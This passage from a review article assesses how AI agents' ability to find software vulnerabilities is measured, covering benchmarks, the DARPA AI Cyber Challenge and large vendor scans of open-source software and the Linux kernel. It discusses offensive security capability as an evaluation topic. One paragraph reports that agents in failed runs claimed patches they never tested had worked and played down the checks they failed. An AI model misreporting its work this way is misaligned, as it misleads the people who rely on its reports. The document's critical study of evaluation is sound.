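All 920 flaws were public before they entered the benchmark. To check whether models had memorised them, Shi and colleagues compared success on flaws disclosed before and after each model's knowledge cutoff. With the $10 limit, Opus 4.5 succeeded on 19.4% of the earlier flaws and 18.8% of the later ones. Without the limit, it succeeded on 34.2% and 34.8%. GPT-5.2's rate fell from 21.7% on the earlier flaws to 13.0% on the later ones.

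None of these differences is statistically significant, and Shi and colleagues conclude that memorisation does not noticeably affect the results. The evidence is fairly reassuring for Opus 4.5 but weak for GPT-5.2. The published percentages and p-values imply that only about 46 flaws came after GPT-5.2's cutoff and that it solved about six of them. With so few flaws, the result is compatible with both no effect and a drop of almost 20 points.

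An alternative is to use flaws that have never been public. *ZeroDayBench* (2026), which Lee and colleagues cite in their SEC-bench Pro paper, tests agents on unseen zero-days, vulnerabilities that a program's developers don't yet know about.

Shi and colleagues also studied 200 of Opus 4.5's runs in detail. Some agents ran out of money or room for more text, and others gave up after a few failed ideas or tried inputs largely at random. Often the agent found the right region of code but could not work out how to reach it with an input. In some failed runs, the agent reported a successful patch that it had never tested, or stressed the steps that had worked and played down the checks it had failed. Shi and colleagues do not say how often this happened, but such misreporting is a good reason to score agents by running the program and to stop them from editing the tests, as CyberGym-E2E does.

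### Reaching code instead of finding flaws

Unlike the CyberGym-E2E team, Shi, Lin and colleagues (*SWE-Test*, 2026) do not score discovery by flaws at all. They argue that recall on a list of known flaws is misleading, since an agent that finds a real flaw outside the list gets no credit for it. They also dislike single pass-or-fail scores, which do not show whether an agent misunderstood the code, built the wrong input or made poor use of feedback.

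Their solution is to ask agents to reach particular branches of a program. They first fuzz the program, and whenever an input takes a new branch, they save the branch, the input and the chain of function calls that led there. An agent later receives the source code and the branch's location, and has to write its own input to reach that branch. The saved input is hidden from the agent, but it proves that the branch can be reached.

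An input earns 2 points if it takes the target branch and 1 point if it only reaches the function containing that branch. If it does not reach the function, it earns between 0 and 1, depending on how much of the saved path it follows. In the image library, the target might be the branch that handles an empty block. A file that the library rejects at the header would earn a fraction of a point, a valid image without an empty block would earn 1 point, and a valid image with an empty block would earn 2.

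SWE-Test has three modes, which between them use 22 C and C++ programs.

| Mode | What the agent receives | Test set | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-loop | Source code and a target branch | 60 tasks in 16 programs | Whether the input takes the branch |
| Feedback-enabled | The same, plus a tool that scores each attempt | The same 60 tasks | The same |
| Online Arena | Source code, inputs from 72 hours of fuzzing and a coverage tool, but no target | 11 programs, five of them also in the other modes | Gain in coverage |

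In the two fixed-target modes, seven Chinese models running in Claude Code took the target branch in 19.3% of attempts without feedback and 36.4% with it. With feedback, they reached the right function more often (75.2% of attempts, up from 62.6%) and were more likely to take the branch once there. The best model, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, depended on feedback least, taking the branch in 50.0% of attempts without it and 55.0% with it. The study included no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

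With feedback, the seven models reached the function but missed the branch in 163 of 420 attempts, and failed to reach the function in 104. Shi, Lin and colleagues conclude that working out the exact conditions on an input is the main bottleneck, more than finding a path through the code. This holds for the tasks they set, but the agent always knows which branch to aim for in the fixed-target modes, so these modes don't measure how well it would choose where to look, which is a large part of discovery.

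The scores also depend heavily on the agent scaffold. With feedback, Qwen3.7-Max passed 30.0% of the tasks in Claude Code, 13.3% in Alibaba's own Qwen Coder and none in Terminus 2, a general-purpose scaffold. Kimi-K2.6 passed 16.7% of the tasks in Kimi Code, its developer's scaffold, but 3.7% in Terminus 2, where it made over three times as many tool calls. GLM-5.1 scored 25.0% with feedback at low reasoning effort and 38.3% at high, but with 60 tasks and one attempt at each, chance could account for a difference of that size.

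### An open search scored by coverage

In the Online Arena, the agent chooses its own targets. It has 12 hours to reach as much new code as it can, and it also looks for bugs as it goes. Because it starts with the inputs from 72 hours of fuzzing, the easily reached code is already covered. The score is based on the share of the remaining code that the agent manages to cover:

score = (final coverage − starting coverage) / (100 − starting coverage)

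If coverage rises from 60% to 70%, the agent has covered 10 of the remaining 40 percentage points and scores 0.25. Shi, Lin and colleagues calculate this score separately for functions, lines, branches and regions (short stretches of code that run together), then average the results.

| Model | Average score on 11 programs | Confirmed bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max-Preview | 0.31 | 7 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.30 | 4 |
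| GLM-5.2 | 0.29 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.28 | 2 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 0.25 | 0 |

The bug counts add up to 18, but some models found the same bugs, so only 13 were distinct. Shi, Lin and colleagues checked them by hand and used the developers' reports or fixes to identify duplicates. The 13 bugs were in six programs, but half of the 18 detections were in one, the JavaScript engine QuickJS. Some of the bugs may not be vulnerabilities, because agents could also report hangs, memory leaks and incorrect results.

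The models with higher coverage generally found more bugs, but with only five models and so few bugs, this is weak evidence that coverage measures skill at discovery. Coverage and bug counts often rank the models differently on individual programs. On CPython, the standard version of Python, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had by far the best coverage but found no bugs, while Qwen3.8-Max-Preview covered much less and found two. An agent that spots a suspicious calculation in code the fuzzer has already run could find a serious flaw without raising coverage.

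Unlike a list of known flaws, this score cannot be exhausted by agents that find everything on the list, and a model cannot raise it by remembering an old advisory. Agents also reached code that fuzzing had missed. On the database engine SQLite, all five models covered more than half of the code that remained. However, the study did not run the fuzzer for another 12 hours as a comparison, so it does not show how much of the gain required an agent. As with other coverage scores, the highest possible value is also unknown.

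### Attacks on running applications

CyberGym-E2E relies on sanitizers, so it misses most logic errors. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared four ways of using language models to look for them and found that the simplest methods worked best. To score these errors automatically, an evaluator needs some other sign that an attack has worked.

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) used the developers' fixes for this purpose. It contains 40 flaws, found in 25 systems, for which companies had paid rewards of $10 to $30,485. One flaw, in Lunary, a platform for AI developers, let users delete other people's projects. In the detection task, the agent receives the code, a running copy of the system and, where needed, user accounts, but no information about the flaw. It must write a script that carries out an attack.

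The evaluator runs the attack script on the current version of the system and then on several repaired versions, each with a different known flaw fixed. For example, if the attack works on the current version but fails on the one that checks who owns a project, the agent has found the deletion flaw. This applies the paired test to every known flaw, and it identifies which flaw the agent found more directly than CyberGym-E2E's final check does. An attack can also pass by breaking a general rule, such as by making the server unavailable. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that finding a flaw missing from the benchmark otherwise earns no credit.

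Detection was much harder than patching for 2025 models. With up to three attempts per task, the best agent, OpenAI's Codex with o3, succeeded on 12.5% of the detection tasks and 90% of the patching tasks. When Zhang and colleagues told agents only the general type of weakness, the total rewards for the flaws they detected rose from $9,700 to $18,705. These scores are now too old to indicate what current agents can do.

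MobileCybench doesn't need a complete list of flaws because its probes check security properties instead of particular flaws. Zhang, Huang and colleagues wrote 495 probes for 13 Android apps, which took about 30 hours per app. One probe detected a previously unreported flaw in the home-automation app Home Assistant, which accepted location reports from any other app on the phone. The system can unlock the front door when the phone arrives home, so a false report could unlock it. The probe compares the location stored on the server with the original one.

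Five agents, with two attempts at each task, triggered probes in 124 runs. General checks for crashes, leaked secrets and altered records ran in 80 of those runs and produced none of the triggers. Crash checks like those in CyberGym-E2E and the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition for automated security systems, would therefore probably have missed nearly everything these agents found.

The best agent, OpenCode with GPT-5.6 Sol, triggered a probe in seven of the 13 apps when it attacked from another app on the same phone without source code. All five agents triggered probes in only two of 12 apps when they attacked remotely. Access to source code raised the overall rate only from 28.8% to 32.8%. Refusals lowered some scores. Claude Opus 5 refused to continue in 42.4% of its runs, so its results reflect its developer's safeguards as well as its skill.

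A probe shows which rule an attack broke, but not which mistake in the code allowed it. Zhang, Huang and colleagues therefore replayed each successful attack on versions with and without a known fix, much as BountyBench does. They traced the attacks to 19 vulnerabilities, three of which accounted for 57 of the 124 successful runs. Counting successful runs would have greatly overstated how many different vulnerabilities were found.

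Work on the benchmark uncovered 23 previously unreported vulnerabilities, 12 of which maintainers had confirmed when the paper appeared. These findings are good evidence that the probes detect real problems. But the researchers chose the properties partly by watching trial runs of agents, so the probes may favour the kinds of flaw that agents already tend to find.

The reason an agent failed can still be unclear. *AgentXploit* (2026) addresses this with 72 tasks from 12 projects, and each task can run in separate modes. In one mode, the agent only analyses the code. In another, it receives a description of the flaw and only has to exploit it. In the full test, it must do both without the description. An agent that succeeds with the description but fails without it probably has trouble finding flaws.

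### Newer models and developers' own tests

The newest models in the CyberGym-E2E study, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, are now well behind the best. More recent evidence comes largely from developers' own tests, which they describe in less detail. Anthropic regularly runs its models on about a thousand OSS-Fuzz projects and grades the worst crash they cause in each one on a five-step scale, from an ordinary crash to complete control of the program. In a September 2026 system card, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Claude Opus 5 on this test. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) says Anthropic has since reported a further improvement in vulnerability discovery for Mythos 5.2.

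A model can score higher on the five-step scale either by finding a flaw that an older model missed or by doing more with the same flaw. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* warns against confusing these two abilities when reading Anthropic's claims. They can improve at very different rates. For example, one experiment involved no discovery because it used flaws that Opus 4.6 had already found in Firefox. Opus 4.6 produced only two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181.

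Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes FrontierCyber, an outside test in which models pursue security objectives on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol at the easy, medium and hard levels, and it found and exploited several zero-days. Most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved, and neither model solved any at the highest level. Some challenges can be solved by exploiting a known vulnerability in a realistic setting, so FrontierCyber does not measure discovery alone.

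## The AI Cyber Challenge, a competition in discovery and repair

Like CyberGym-E2E, the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) tested finding, triggering and repairing flaws, but it used new flaws instead of old public ones. DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran the competition from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, its counterpart for health. Forty-two teams entered and seven reached the final in summer 2025. Together, their systems found 54 of the 63 flaws the organisers planted in real open-source projects. In a later experiment, plain fuzzing without a language model found 34 of the 63.

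### How the final worked

The systems had to run without human help. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), teams lost access to their own cloud accounts when the round opened. Each system had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for commercial language models. It had no internet access except to those models and whatever it needed to build the programs. Challenges arrived in batches over about 143 hours.

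Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analysed the final in *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, using the official database, the source code of all seven systems and discussions with the teams. Their account is well informed but not independent, because many of these researchers came from the winner, Team Atlanta, and others from the organisers or two other finalists.

The 48 scored challenges came from 24 projects, 14 in C and ten in Java. The projects ranged from 16,000 to 4.9 million lines of code. In 16 "full-scan" challenges, a flaw could be anywhere in the project, and the system had 12 hours to search. In the other 32, called "delta-scan", the system received a change to the code and had six hours to find flaws that the change introduced or exposed. Thirty of the 63 planted flaws were in delta-scan challenges, in changes of 163 to 1,407 lines. Several challenges had no planted flaw, so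 a system could score on them only by finding a naturally occurring one.

The organisers supplied harnesses with every scored challenge, and the rules defined a vulnerability as something that causes a crash through one of those harnesses. Five more challenges came without harnesses and did not count towards the score. The results therefore provide almost no evidence about harness writing.

### How discoveries and patches scored

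A system could earn points for four kinds of submission.

| Submission | Most points | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| PoC (the rules call it a "proof of vulnerability") | 2 | Crash the program reliably through a supplied harness |
| Patch | 6 | Remove at least one flaw and pass the project's functional tests |
| Verdict on a warning | 1 | Judge correctly whether a warning sent by the organisers describes a real flaw |
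| Bundle | 7 | Link a PoC, patch or warning that concern the same flaw (a wrong link loses points) |

Patches were worth more than PoCs because a fix saves a developer more work. The first three kinds of submission also lost value with time, down to half at the deadline. For PoCs and patches, the multiplier was:

time factor = 0.5 + time left / (2 × time allowed)

The total for each challenge was then multiplied by an accuracy factor:

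accuracy factor = 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴

Here *r* is the share of the system's counted submissions that were accurate. Suppose the hypothetical image library is a six-hour challenge, and a system submits a PoC after one hour and a patch after three. The PoC earns 2 × 0.917 = 1.83 points and the patch 6 × 0.75 = 4.5. Bundling them correctly adds half of their combined value, for a total of 9.5. If the system also submits one failed patch alongside the accurate PoC, patch and bundle, *r* falls to 0.75 and the total only to 9.46. With seven failed patches, *r* falls to 0.3 and the total to 7.2.

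A maintainer who had to read seven bad patches to get one good one would probably be less forgiving. Wrong submissions also didn't lower a system's score on a challenge where it had no accurate ones, because that score was already zero. The final score is therefore a weak measure of how much useless work a system creates.

Extra PoCs for the same flaw did not reduce accuracy, but only the last one scored, so resubmitting reduced the points awarded for speed. Extra patches did count as inaccurate, so a system had to work out which crashes had the same cause before submitting several patches. Crashes caused by harness mistakes earned no points but did not reduce accuracy.

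The patch test was stricter than a test with a single PoC because a patch had to stop every PoC collected for a flaw, including those from rival teams and the organisers. People also reviewed patches after the round, which matters because automatic checks can miss errors. When Zhang, Park and colleagues ran two simple patching agents on the 63 flaws, experts found that 38% and 46% of the patches that passed automatic checks were wrong. One patch for an image library stopped the crash but produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures.

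### Results and differences between teams

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reported that the seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). In the semifinal a year earlier, which used different challenges, the figures were 37% and 25%. The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA first counted 18 of these, with 11 patches, and the later analysis counted 25 in ten projects, 12 of them patched.

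No single system matched the combined total. In the next table, the number of flaws each team proved with a PoC comes from *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), the winning team's report on its system. The other figures come from the later analysis, with accepted patches calculated from its accuracy rates.

| Team | Final score | Flaws proved | Patches accepted | Spent on models | Total spent |
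|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 43 | 31 of 37 | $29,400 | $103,300 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 28 | 19 of 24 | $21,100 | $39,600 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 34 | 20 of 63 | $11,500 | $31,800 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 28 | 14 of 60 | $12,200 | $75,400 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 28 | 11 of 11 | $2,900 | $57,800 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 41 | 3 of 4 | $1,100 | $39,800 |
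| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1 | 1 of 3 | $600 | $7,800 |

Real flaws could score too, so the counts of proved flaws may include some and are not shares of the 63.

The final score is a poor guide to which system was best at discovery. 42-b3yond-6ug proved almost as many flaws as the winner but came sixth, because a bug in its patch submission lost it most of its patch points. It would have come second on discovery points alone. Theori would have beaten Trail of Bits if it had not lost 16.3 points to an accuracy penalty. That penalty was only about 7% of Theori's points, even though fewer than a third of its patches were accepted.

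Zhang, Park and colleagues conclude that stability accounts for most of the gap between teams. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early on but then stopped scoring, probably because of Wireshark, a network analysis program whose 47 compiled harnesses take up about a terabyte of disk space. Lacrosse's main scheduler ran out of memory and never recovered. Even the winning system silently failed on every challenge from one Java project. A low score may therefore reflect a weak method or a crashed server, and the logs are too incomplete to tell which. Each system ran only once in the scored final, so nobody can estimate how much the results would vary if it were repeated.

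DARPA reported a cost of about $152 per "competition task", which *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, a presentation by Carney, the programme's manager, describes as the cost per successful PoC, patch, verdict or bundle. Carney puts total spending at $359,000, including $82,000 on language models. Dividing that total by $152 gives about 2,360 successes, but the teams' accuracy figures imply that only about 430 scored. The $152 average probably includes duplicates, since Lacrosse's system alone produced more than 1,200 PoCs for one flaw. Dividing each team's spending by the number of flaws it proved gives roughly $900 to $2,700 per flaw for the top six teams, including the cost of patching.

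### How much was due to language models

Zhang, Park and colleagues tested which planted flaws needed more than fuzzing by running ordinary fuzzers on the harnesses that could reach them. They used 16 processor cores per harness for up to six hours, repeated this three times and combined the results. The fuzzers found 34 of the 63 flaws, and the results differed greatly between programming languages.

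| | Planted flaws | Found by plain fuzzing | Found only by the teams' systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 40 | 30 | 8 |
| Java | 23 | 4 | 14 |
| Total | 63 | 34 | 22 |

Plain fuzzing had also found the other 32 flaws that the teams found. So about 41% of the teams' planted-flaw finds (22 of 54) required something beyond plain fuzzing, at least at this budget.

The researchers attribute most of this advantage to language models. Few teams had improved their fuzzers in other ways, and three systems that consisted mostly of basic fuzzing and language models each found several flaws that fuzzing missed. Fifteen of the 22 flaws were in delta-scan challenges, where a model could read the change and work out what input would trigger the flaw. Others required input in a complicated format, such as a spreadsheet, or text that the program decodes before using. A model can learn such a format from the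 source code.

The split is approximate. The fuzzers might have found some of the 22 with more time or better starting inputs, so not all of them necessarily required a model. The fuzzers also had an easier job than the teams' systems, because the researchers ran them only on harnesses known to reach a flaw. And the organisers had deliberately made many flaws easy to find, including most of those in Wireshark, to test patching and the handling of duplicates. The fuzzers' 54% success rate is therefore partly a result of which challenges were chosen.

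The records of individual systems also leave it unclear how much the models contributed. 42-b3yond-6ug relied mainly on fuzzing and conventional program analysis, used models for supporting jobs such as writing starting inputs, and still proved 41 flaws. This is good evidence that a system could do well at discovery while spending little on models. But a single starting input from a model may let a fuzzer reach code it otherwise never would, so low spending does not prove that the models contributed little.

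The same problem affects the winning system's figures. Kim and colleagues report that the ordinary fuzzers supplied with the challenges produced 49.2% of their 118 verified PoCs, while their main language-model agent produced 5.9%. They credited each PoC to the component that produced the final input, but components shared inputs and models suggested suspicious code for the system to concentrate on, so a PoC credited to a fuzzer could depend partly on a model's work. The logs were also incomplete, and several PoCs could concern the same flaw.

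Measuring the language models' contribution directly would require running each system with its models switched off, on the same challenges and with the same computing budget. Nobody did this in the competition, and Zhang, Park and colleagues considered it too expensive for their analysis. They estimate that a system that reliably combined plain fuzzing with a simple patching agent would have finished in the top three. The systems in the final used mid-2025 models, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o3, so the balance between language models and plain fuzzing may well be different now.

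### Planted flaws as an answer key

Planted flaws give the evaluator a known total to measure recall against, and models cannot have memorised them. The organisers wrote most of the 63 flaws by hand, modelling them on past vulnerabilities, and included a few real ones they came across while preparing the challenges.

A planted flaw may be easier to notice than a natural one, though. In *AIxCC curl details* (2025), the maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, examined the six flaws planted in his project. Three were nearly identical mistakes in code for invented network protocols, one named "totallyfineprotocl". He found the flaws fairly straightforward and suspected that many modern tools would catch them. Some flaws elsewhere in the final were artificial back doors labelled with the word "flag", as in a hacking contest, and the right repair was to delete them.

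But a flaw that is obvious to a reader can still be hard to trigger. The teams and plain fuzzing both failed to trigger two of the six curl flaws, because the input first had to pass through several steps of encryption or similar transformations. Recall in this competition measures whether a system can produce a crash, so it may understate how many flaws a model could have pointed out.

The curl maintainer had heard that the general idea was to put old flaws back into the code, as Magma did, and did not know why the organisers hadn't done so for curl. Old flaws would have been natural, but models might have memorised them. Anyone could expose newly planted flaws, however, by comparing the challenge with the project's public code. DARPA's rules prohibited this, and an evaluator who reuses the method would need a similar rule or an effective way to block access to the public code.

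The number of planted flaws also depends on how the evaluator counts them. DARPA originally announced 70 and later corrected this to 63, which raised the reported discovery rate from 77% to 86% although the systems had found no more flaws. Five of the 63 were the same mistake repeated within one function of the networking program shadowsocks. Some systems treated these five as duplicates and lost credit, while some patches fixed all five together. Six more were in one harness for the Java library PDFBox, and all caused the program to hang or run out of memory. One easily triggered hang kept stopping the fuzzer before it could reach deeper flaws. These two clusters make up 17% of the planted flaws, so overall recall depends heavily on how a system handles two unusual cases.

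The flaws were no longer new when *FuzzingBrain V2* (2026) reused 40 of them after the competition. According to the paper, its system found 36 and Claude Code found 26. If these are the final's 40 C flaws, plain fuzzing had found 30 of them, so Claude Code did worse than a fuzzer with no model. However, the budgets were not matched, and systems developed after the final could benefit from its published lessons.

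### The winning system outside the competition

All seven teams released their code, but others could hardly use it. In *OSS-CRS*, Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that the systems depended on a cloud environment that had since shut down. ATLANTIS, Team Atlanta's system, needed more than 20 virtual machines and 42 terabytes of storage. The researchers, some of whom had built ATLANTIS, therefore created a common framework, also called OSS-CRS, and moved three of ATLANTIS's bug-finding components to it. Each component took between one and about four days of work, and the main search methods stayed almost unchanged.

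They then ran the adapted system on eight OSS-Fuzz projects. Each run used half of one 32-core machine for up to 24 hours, with a $50 limit on language model spending. The system found ten previously unknown bugs, including three of high severity. When the paper appeared in March 2026, maintainers had fixed three of the ten, confirmed one, and not yet replied about the other six.

This is better evidence of practical value than the competition score, because nobody had planted these bugs and some of the projects had already been fuzzed for years. It also shows that at least part of the winning system works without a budget of $135,000. Model fees for the eight projects totaled at most $400, which is at most $40 per bug, or $100 for each of the four bugs that maintainers had accepted.

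However, eight projects are too few to estimate how often the system would succeed elsewhere, and there is no list of the bugs it missed. OSS-CRS includes a plain fuzzer as a baseline, but Chin and colleagues did not report running it on the same projects, so the contribution of language models is as unclear here as in the final. They also did not report how many crashes they rejected before settling on the ten, so the system's precision is unknown. The framework still needs someone to supply at least one harness per project.

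## Results from scanning real software

Benchmarks and competitions mostly start from flaws that someone already knows about. Companies also run language models on widely used software, where nobody knows what flaws exist, and publish the number of vulnerabilities found. These counts are the most direct evidence that models can discover flaws that matter, but they can change enormously depending on how thoroughly the findings are checked. In a comparison Google published in October 2026, the ranking of a fuzzer and a language model reversed twice as the researcher filtered out minor bugs and duplicates.

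### A fuzzer and a model on the same code

*Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) comes from Project Zero, Google's team for finding unknown vulnerabilities. It compares two systems that search for bugs in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Fuzzilli is a fuzzer that tests JavaScript engines with programs it generates. Big Sleep is a language-model agent that reviews new code changes and writes a proof of concept (PoC) for any bug it finds.

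Both systems look for bugs in newly added code and report through the same service, which does basic sorting of crashes and files them in Chrome's issue tracker. Fuzzilli usually starts testing a change within a few hours, while Big Sleep runs once a day. Groß counted their reports from April to September 2026, because Big Sleep's automatic runs began in April.

| Reports counted | Fuzzilli | Big Sleep |
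|---|---|---|
| All reports | 316 | 441 |
| Labelled as vulnerabilities | 178 | 95 |
| Vulnerabilities that developers acted on | 37 | 45 |

Big Sleep's larger total came partly from configuration and integration problems in V8, which were real mistakes but had little effect on security. Counting only vulnerabilities removed many of these and put Fuzzilli well ahead.

That count still included duplicates and reports of intended behaviour. In one case, the service filed a Fuzzilli crash, assigned it to an engineer, and closed it the same day because the test input no longer triggered the crash. Developers had most likely just fixed the same bug under another report. The service had not matched the two reports because their call stacks differed slightly.

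Groß kept a report only if at least one fix referred to it and nobody had marked it as a duplicate or as intended behaviour. This left 21% of Fuzzilli's vulnerability reports and 47% of Big Sleep's.

A fix is good evidence that a report was right, because V8's developers agreed that the code needed to change. But the count also partly depends on which system is faster, because developers will probably mark the later report as a duplicate if both systems find the same bug. The final gap is also small. Two equally productive systems would differ by eight or more among 82 reports about four times in ten by chance.

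Big Sleep's tie on V8 with Fuzzilli, a target-specific fuzzer, is still a big change from 2024. In October 2024, Big Sleep found a flaw in the database engine SQLite, which the developers fixed the day they heard about it, before it reached an official release. Project Zero (2024) believed this was the first public case of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory error in widely used software. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Says Its AI Found SQLite Vulnerability That Fuzzing Missed*, Google's researchers could not find the flaw again with ordinary fuzzing, but they still expected a target-specific fuzzer to do at least as well as the model.

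Groß did not compare what the two systems cost per bug. Google has put some work into making the shared reporting service efficient but has not done the same for Big Sleep, and it has not tuned either system to find bugs cheaply. A comparison now would mostly measure how much effort Google's engineers had put into reducing costs.

### How much the two systems overlap

In the issue tracker, the vulnerabilities the two systems reported overlapped by 25%. Groß warns that this method tends to underestimate the true overlap. One likely reason is that developers may fix a bug soon after the first report, before the other system can find it. Project Zero therefore ran separate experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023 and estimated that the two systems could in principle overlap by about 60%. That estimate may be too high if Big Sleep's model learned about some of the older flaws in training.

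Overlap also gives a rare clue to how much both systems miss. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching two samples and seeing how many animals appear in both, and the same formula works for bugs:

estimated total = (found by A × found by B) / found by both

Suppose two systems each find 40 vulnerabilities. If they have 10 in common (25%), the estimated total is 160, so each system has found 25% of them. If they have 24 in common (60%), the estimated total is 67, so each has found 60%.

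The formula assumes that the two searches are independent, which is doubtful here. Some bugs are easy for any method to find, which increases the overlap and makes the estimated total too small. Others are easy for only one method to find, which reduces the overlap and makes the estimate too large. The estimate also excludes bugs that neither system could ever find.

Under either overlap estimate, a large share of the vulnerabilities could be found by only one of the two systems, and Groß recommends that companies use both. Team Atlanta's *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs* reaches the same conclusion from a benchmark of Java programs, because models are good at constructing complicated inputs and fuzzers are good at quickly trying millions of small variations. Seven vulnerabilities in that benchmark were found only when agents and a fuzzer worked together.

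The near-tie on V8 may not hold for other software. JavaScript engines are unusual in having a fuzzer that specialists designed for them, and Groß leaves other targets to future work. For a library whose only harness covers a fifth of its code, an agent that can read the rest would have a much bigger advantage.

### Vulnerabilities found with model-written harnesses

Google also uses language models to improve fuzzing. Its 2023 trial on tinyxml2 showed that model-written harnesses could run more code. Google later credited harnesses written entirely by a model with finding two vulnerabilities in projects that people had fuzzed for years. By November 2024, Google (2024) had reported 26 new vulnerabilities, all found with harnesses that models had written or improved, according to the security company ReversingLabs. One of them, in OpenSSL, had probably been there for two decades, and Google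 believes that no existing human-written harness could have found it.

The 26 vulnerabilities are a small part of what OSS-Fuzz finds. SecurityWeek reported that the service had helped find and fix more than 10,000 security bugs by the time of the 2023 trial, and the total was over 13,000 by May 2025. The 26 are less than 1% of that increase. But they were in projects where years of fuzzing had already removed the easy bugs, so each was probably harder to find than a typical OSS-Fuzz bug, which may have entered the code only recently.

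The yield was also low for the amount of new code covered. The harnesses had by then covered more than 370,000 new lines, or about 14,000 for each vulnerability. Some of the vulnerabilities, including the one in cJSON, were in code that was already covered. Google explains that the same lines can behave differently under different settings, and recommends writing varied harnesses even for functions that already have one. Part of the benefit may therefore come from having another harness, whoever wrote it. Separating that from the benefit of using a language model would require people to write an equal number of new harnesses for the same projects.

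The count of 26 vulnerabilities also excludes the false crashes that Google's engineers had to reject. Amusuo and colleagues' later experiment with the same framework suggests there were many, since 70% of the crashes in that experiment counted as false.

Google has since given models a wider role. Its *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes how Chrome's security team uses Gemini models to automate finding, triaging and patching vulnerabilities.

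### Thirty-eight thousand candidates

Anthropic's scan of open-source software is much larger, and the company publishes how many findings have reached each stage of checking. The November figures below come from Anthropic (2026). The May figures for reports and patches come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), those for reviewed and confirmed findings come from SecurityWeek, and the number of candidates comes from Garrity, writing for the security company VulnCheck.

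| Stage | Late May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Anthropic's models produced, before anyone has checked it. Six outside firms then try to reproduce each candidate they receive, decide whether it is real, rate its severity and write a report for the maintainers.

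The firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but these were not a random sample, because Anthropic gives priority to findings of high or critical severity. The precision of the whole scan could be anywhere from 16%, if every unreviewed candidate is wrong, to 99%, if every one is right.

The 94.2% also includes bugs that somebody had already reported and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because an attacker could not normally reach the faulty code. The firms made this judgement, not the maintainers, and Anthropic accepts that the firms sometimes make mistakes. It considers the number of patches a more reliable measure, though a slow one.

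Only 1,862 of the 5,087 reports had passed the outside review. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 (63%) to maintainers directly, in some cases because maintainers had asked for unchecked findings, and warns that these may include false positives. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of the 5,087 reports, which means only that they had replied. They had patched 12%, up from 6% in May.

The November update listed fewer reports than October's because Anthropic had discovered that many of the findings it had reported duplicated others on its list.

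Human review is the slowest step. Between May and November, the models produced almost 15,000 new candidates and the firms reviewed about 4,500, less than a third as many, so the unreviewed backlog rose from roughly 21,000 to 31,600.

A smaller scan of Firefox had better validation because the browser's own developers judged the results. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity Firefox flaws fixed in all of 2025.

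### Exploits as proof

OpenAI dealt with the review problem by having its system demonstrate each vulnerability. *A thousand fewer paths to root* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes a single run on the Linux kernel that validated 948 vulnerabilities and generated patches for them. Each could let an ordinary user take full control of a computer. The system identified 1,724 flaws in total and exploited 948 of them in tests, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026), which quotes the news site Axios.

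A working exploit is stronger evidence than a crash or a reviewer's opinion because it shows that the flaw is real and matters for security. A mistake in a fuzz harness could not produce one. If each of the 948 exploits depends on a different flaw, at least 55% of the 1,724 findings were real. The true share is probably higher, since the other 776 may include real flaws that the system could not exploit or that do not give an attacker full control.

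Counting exploits can overstate the number of flaws, because two exploits can depend on the same flaw. An evaluator could apply Klees and colleagues' rule by testing every exploit against every patch and counting all the exploits that a single patch stops as one flaw.

Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel security issues*, also reports that people were already discussing a third of the flaws in public. If that share applies to all 948, about 630 were new to the public, which is still a very large number for one run on such closely examined code.

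The run cost $1.2 million in model fees, which *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) calculates as about $1,280 per vulnerability. This is within the $900 to $2,700 per flaw that the top teams in the AI Cyber Challenge spent, but those teams' costs included cloud computing as well as models, and they had to find flaws in many different projects. Model fees also exclude the salaries of the people who built the system.

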